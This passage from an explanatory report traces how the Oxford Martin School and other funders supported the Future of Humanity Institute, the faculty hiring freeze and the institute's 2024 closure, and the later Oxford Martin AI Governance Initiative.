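Outside reviewers could score the shortlisted proposals before the committee met. The division heads would still use their local knowledge in the final decision, but would have to explain why they had passed over a proposal the reviewers ranked highly. The school may already take outside advice informally, but its published account of the process mentions only the committee.

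## What the arrangement meant for the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI studied large questions about humanity's future, such as which disasters could end it and how new technologies might change human life. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), FHI's founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, learned from a colleague that James Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office and received enough money to pay a few people for three years.

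FHI staff liked to say that Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner for donors, though Bostrom remembers no single turning point. Neither account includes a competition like the one later applicants had to win.

### What the school paid

One of Bostrom's first hires, Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, later set out FHI's main sources of income up to 2016:

| Source | Period | Amount |
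|---|---|---|
| The school: first grant and its extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| The school: Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| A private donor, as a supplement to that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Other private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 |

Sandberg puts the split at 60 per cent from the school, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors, which roughly matches the sums. The school's two grants come to £2.5 million. Amlin's money and the £760,000 from individuals bring the total to £4.16 million, giving shares of 60, 22 and 18 per cent. This assumes that the £760,000 includes the £225,000. If it does not, the total is about £4.39 million and the shares are 57, 21 and 22 per cent.

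The split leaves out research grants, however. The European Union paid for FHI's first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, from 2006 to 2008. In 2015 FHI's researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under extreme uncertainty. Adding just the $1.8 million, then worth about £1.2 million, would reduce the school's share to a little under half.

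The first £1.3 million works out at less than £190,000 a year, close to what a five-year programme with the school's maximum award gets today. The funding lasted unusually long. The school extended the three-year grant more than once, and in 2011 it agreed to fund the technology programme, a new project with Bostrom as director, which roughly doubled the yearly rate. Other successful teams also won more money through new projects.

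Sources differ slightly on the dates of the second grant. The Oxford Martin School's page *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* gives 2011 as the programme's start and 2015 as the end of its grant, while Bostrom's *CV* lists him as the programme's director from 2011 to 2014. The school probably agreed to the grant in 2011 and paid most of it over the three years that Sandberg gives.

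### Help of other kinds, and the price of small grants

Martin took a special interest in FHI. He spoke up for it on his visits to Oxford and attended its 2008 conference on global catastrophes. Ian Goldin pressed researchers on the "so what?" question of how their findings could change anything. When they had an answer, the school helped them take it to policymakers abroad. It also put FHI in touch with its other institutes, which worked on narrower subjects.

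FHI would have struggled to persuade conventional funders in 2005. As Sandberg points out, they prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI had none of these. It therefore had a stronger case than most for meeting the test the school later called additionality.

Because the grant was small, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years, and they took on work outside their main interests to bring in money. They tried to give the European Union the results it had paid for while keeping some time for their own questions. Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI produced 40 journal papers and five books, but Sandberg concedes that some of this work may have served the grants more than the institute's purpose. He quotes an online commenter who blamed this on the lack of unrestricted money and of any guarantee of future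 funding, and who feared that private donors would see the scattered results and decide not to give.

The same problem arose later with the Amlin project. Insurers rely on the same few imperfect models of catastrophe risk, so an error in one could hurt many companies at once. FHI helped Amlin study this danger and produced a scoring system for it in 2015. Sandberg found the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI passed it to the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford, which had also grown out of a programme at the school.

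FHI's managers saw one advantage in short contracts. Because the university makes it very hard to dismiss anyone, a post of two or three years let them take a chance on an unusual candidate. Sandberg estimates that about 30 per cent of recruits received an offer to stay after their first contract. He says this favoured people who loved the work over careerists, but it must also have favoured people who could bear the risk of not being kept on.

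### From future technology to jobs

One of the technology programme's two well-known pieces of research was a study of automation by the economist Carl Frey and Osborne, who now co-leads the AI Governance Initiative. They assessed 702 occupations in 2013 and estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation. The Oxford Martin School's *Preparing societies for the future of work* explains that the estimate concerned what machines could do and was not a prediction of how many jobs would disappear, or when. Many readers nevertheless took it as a forecast of job losses.

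In January 2015 the school set up the Oxford Martin Programme on Technology and Employment to continue this research, with Citi's support. The programme later became the Programme on the Future of Work and published seven reports with the bank between 2015 and 2023. This research had an obvious audience in business and government, and it stayed with the school.

The other result was Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. The school lists it among the technology programme's achievements. Bostrom began the book in 2009, while FHI was still funded by its first grant and the extensions, so the school has a fair claim to have supported it. The book's success brought FHI much larger donors. By the school's own standards this was a good outcome, because it had backed a team that others would not and the team no longer needed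 its support.

### A large donor and a small employer

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, became FHI's most important funder. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended £1,620,452 in general support, mainly to build reserves and hire more people. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) described a much larger award in 2018 as the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy.

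The headline figure was a maximum, of which the donors committed £6 million at the start and set aside the rest for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018) lists an award of $12,250,810, roughly 70 per cent of the maximum at the exchange rates of the time. The remainder depended on successful hiring, and only the faculty could hire, so any limit on recruitment would cut FHI's income as well as its staff.

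For a time FHI grew quickly. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined to set up a programme on the governance of AI, which became FHI's largest team. A scheme launched in 2018 gave young researchers two years to work at the institute. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus visitors and interns, and people squeezed desks into every space they could find in the office.

The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement says that the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university, which may be a looser description of the same decision. Sandberg reports that a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent, though he does not say how much, and blames both the freezes and the faculty's limited capacity for hiring.

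The faculty sometimes agreed to exceptions to the freeze for individual posts, and Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $3,121,861 for FHI's research scholars in 2021. Open Philanthropy also supported FHI without going through the university, by recommending £1.5 million to a charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation, for office space that FHI shared with other organisations. This money could not secure contracts for FHI's staff.

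In 2021 Dafoe's team left Oxford and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions. Other researchers left as their contracts ended or they found better prospects. By June 2022, when the senior administrator Tanya Singh resigned, FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. The faculty replaced her with a part-time secondee, although Singh had sometimes worked 22 hours a day.

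In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, with an apology, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him and barred him from contacting his colleagues while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. He returned to work, but late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of FHI's closure from an IT worker who needed Hammond's computer back. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

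### Who was to blame?

Sandberg describes the final years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". An FHI administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, which was the amount needed to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Another researcher, Jan Kulveit, had an offer of money to expand a successful project on forecasting the spread of Covid-19, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

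Bostrom told Ough that the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing that person 40 years later, whereas FHI wanted to change direction quickly. Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* reported that he also complained of a "pressure to conform".

Some of his former colleagues put more of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped to run it, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes small offences, each of which somebody in the faculty had to deal with. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. Once, FHI bought a guest a SIM card and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly bill.

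Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the research scholars' scheme, resigned in August 2021. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it well meant but said it set FHI back about a year in its dealings with the administration.

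The university has said very little about the closure. It told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom reports that officials told him more specifically that the university lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. He says he asked whether the 1996 email had influenced the decision, and they said no. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

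The dates partly support that denial. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have started FHI's decline. But it could have made the university less willing to rescue an institute already in trouble. A private denial to the person concerned is not strong evidence either way.

Most of the evidence about the faculty's behaviour comes from people who worked at FHI. The faculty's chair declined to comment to Ough, so its own account is largely missing. This makes FHI staff's criticism of their own institute more valuable. Sandberg, who plainly resented how the faculty treated the institute, still wrote that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" to build a stable relationship. He also admitted that FHI made serious mistakes in how it communicated with the rest of Oxford.

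Hostility to the subject seems a poor explanation for FHI's closure. The Global Priorities Institute, which did related but more conventional work in the same faculty, stayed open after FHI closed. Within four months of the closure, Oxford also announced a new laboratory in the faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI, with different staff.

Size probably mattered more. A philosophy faculty could put up with an awkward team of four, but a team of 40, most of them on short contracts and many from other disciplines, needed far more appointments, visas and grant agreements than the faculty was used to handling. Sandberg's complaint about limited hiring capacity is close to the reason the university gave Bostrom. But neither explains why Oxford failed to expand that capacity when FHI had brought in the faculty's largest ever donation.

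### Could the school have prevented the closure?

FHI's senior staff considered several solutions. One was to let Bostrom direct the research while a chief executive handled the management. They also discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university, but they were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. Talks about a transfer to the Department of Physics went further. FHI staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had blocked the move, but Ough gives no direct evidence of this.

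They also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which by their own account was badly received. If a donor that had given more than £13 million could not change the arrangement from outside, the school would have needed some other kind of influence to change it.

The school had little influence over the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI's first web page, in 2005, described it as part of the school, but its staff worked for the Faculty of Philosophy. The school's funding had ended by 2015, so when FHI's fundraising was frozen in 2020, the school had no grant to withhold or renew. A new grant would not have solved FHI's problems, because the faculty would still have had to employ the researchers, and the freeze might have prevented FHI from applying.

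The school could perhaps have helped with FHI's move to Physics, because Philosophy and Physics belong to different divisions and the heads of both divisions sit on the school's Management Committee. Neither Sandberg nor Ough mentions any attempt by the school to help. Charles Godfray had praised FHI warmly when it won the 2018 grant, but by then it was a former programme, and the school had current ones to support. Even with the school's help, a transfer would have needed a department willing to take on FHI's administrative problems along with its money.

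### The AI Governance Initiative

On 4 September 2023, a few months before the faculty decided to let FHI's contracts lapse, the school announced three new programmes, including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The school's *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023) said the initiative would anticipate the risks of AI and help governments regulate it. It did not present the initiative as a replacement for FHI, whose subject was much broader.

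The two are nevertheless connected. Osborne came to the initiative from research on jobs that began in Bostrom's technology programme. Robert Trager, the other director, also leads work on international governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager* page. Toby Ord, one of FHI's best-known researchers, moved to the school after the closure to work on AI governance, Ough reports. According to Ough's book, he was at Forethought, a non-profit outside the university, in 2025. He may have held both posts.

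The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also shares FHI's largest donor, Open Philanthropy. The main difference is that the school has a direct interest in the initiative's survival, which it no longer had in FHI's. The initiative describes itself as "housed in the Martin School", though the school does not employ all its staff, as the post in the Department of Engineering Science shows. But an engineering department hires many researchers on short contracts, and should find such posts less of a burden than a philosophy faculty did.

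The AI governance initiative's work is also easier to explain to a university. The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) cites affiliates in senior posts at the EU's AI Office and an official meeting that the initiative held in India before an international summit on AI. FHI had similar influence, but it also studied subjects such as the far future and extraterrestrial life.

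The initiative was still active in late November 2026, when the Oxford Martin School listed new papers on the safety of AI models and robots, and evidence to Parliament that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI systems. Its funding has not yet been tested as FHI's was in 2015. If the school keeps to its five-year limit, its own support will end by the autumn of 2028, and Open Philanthropy's four-year grant should run out around the start of 2029.
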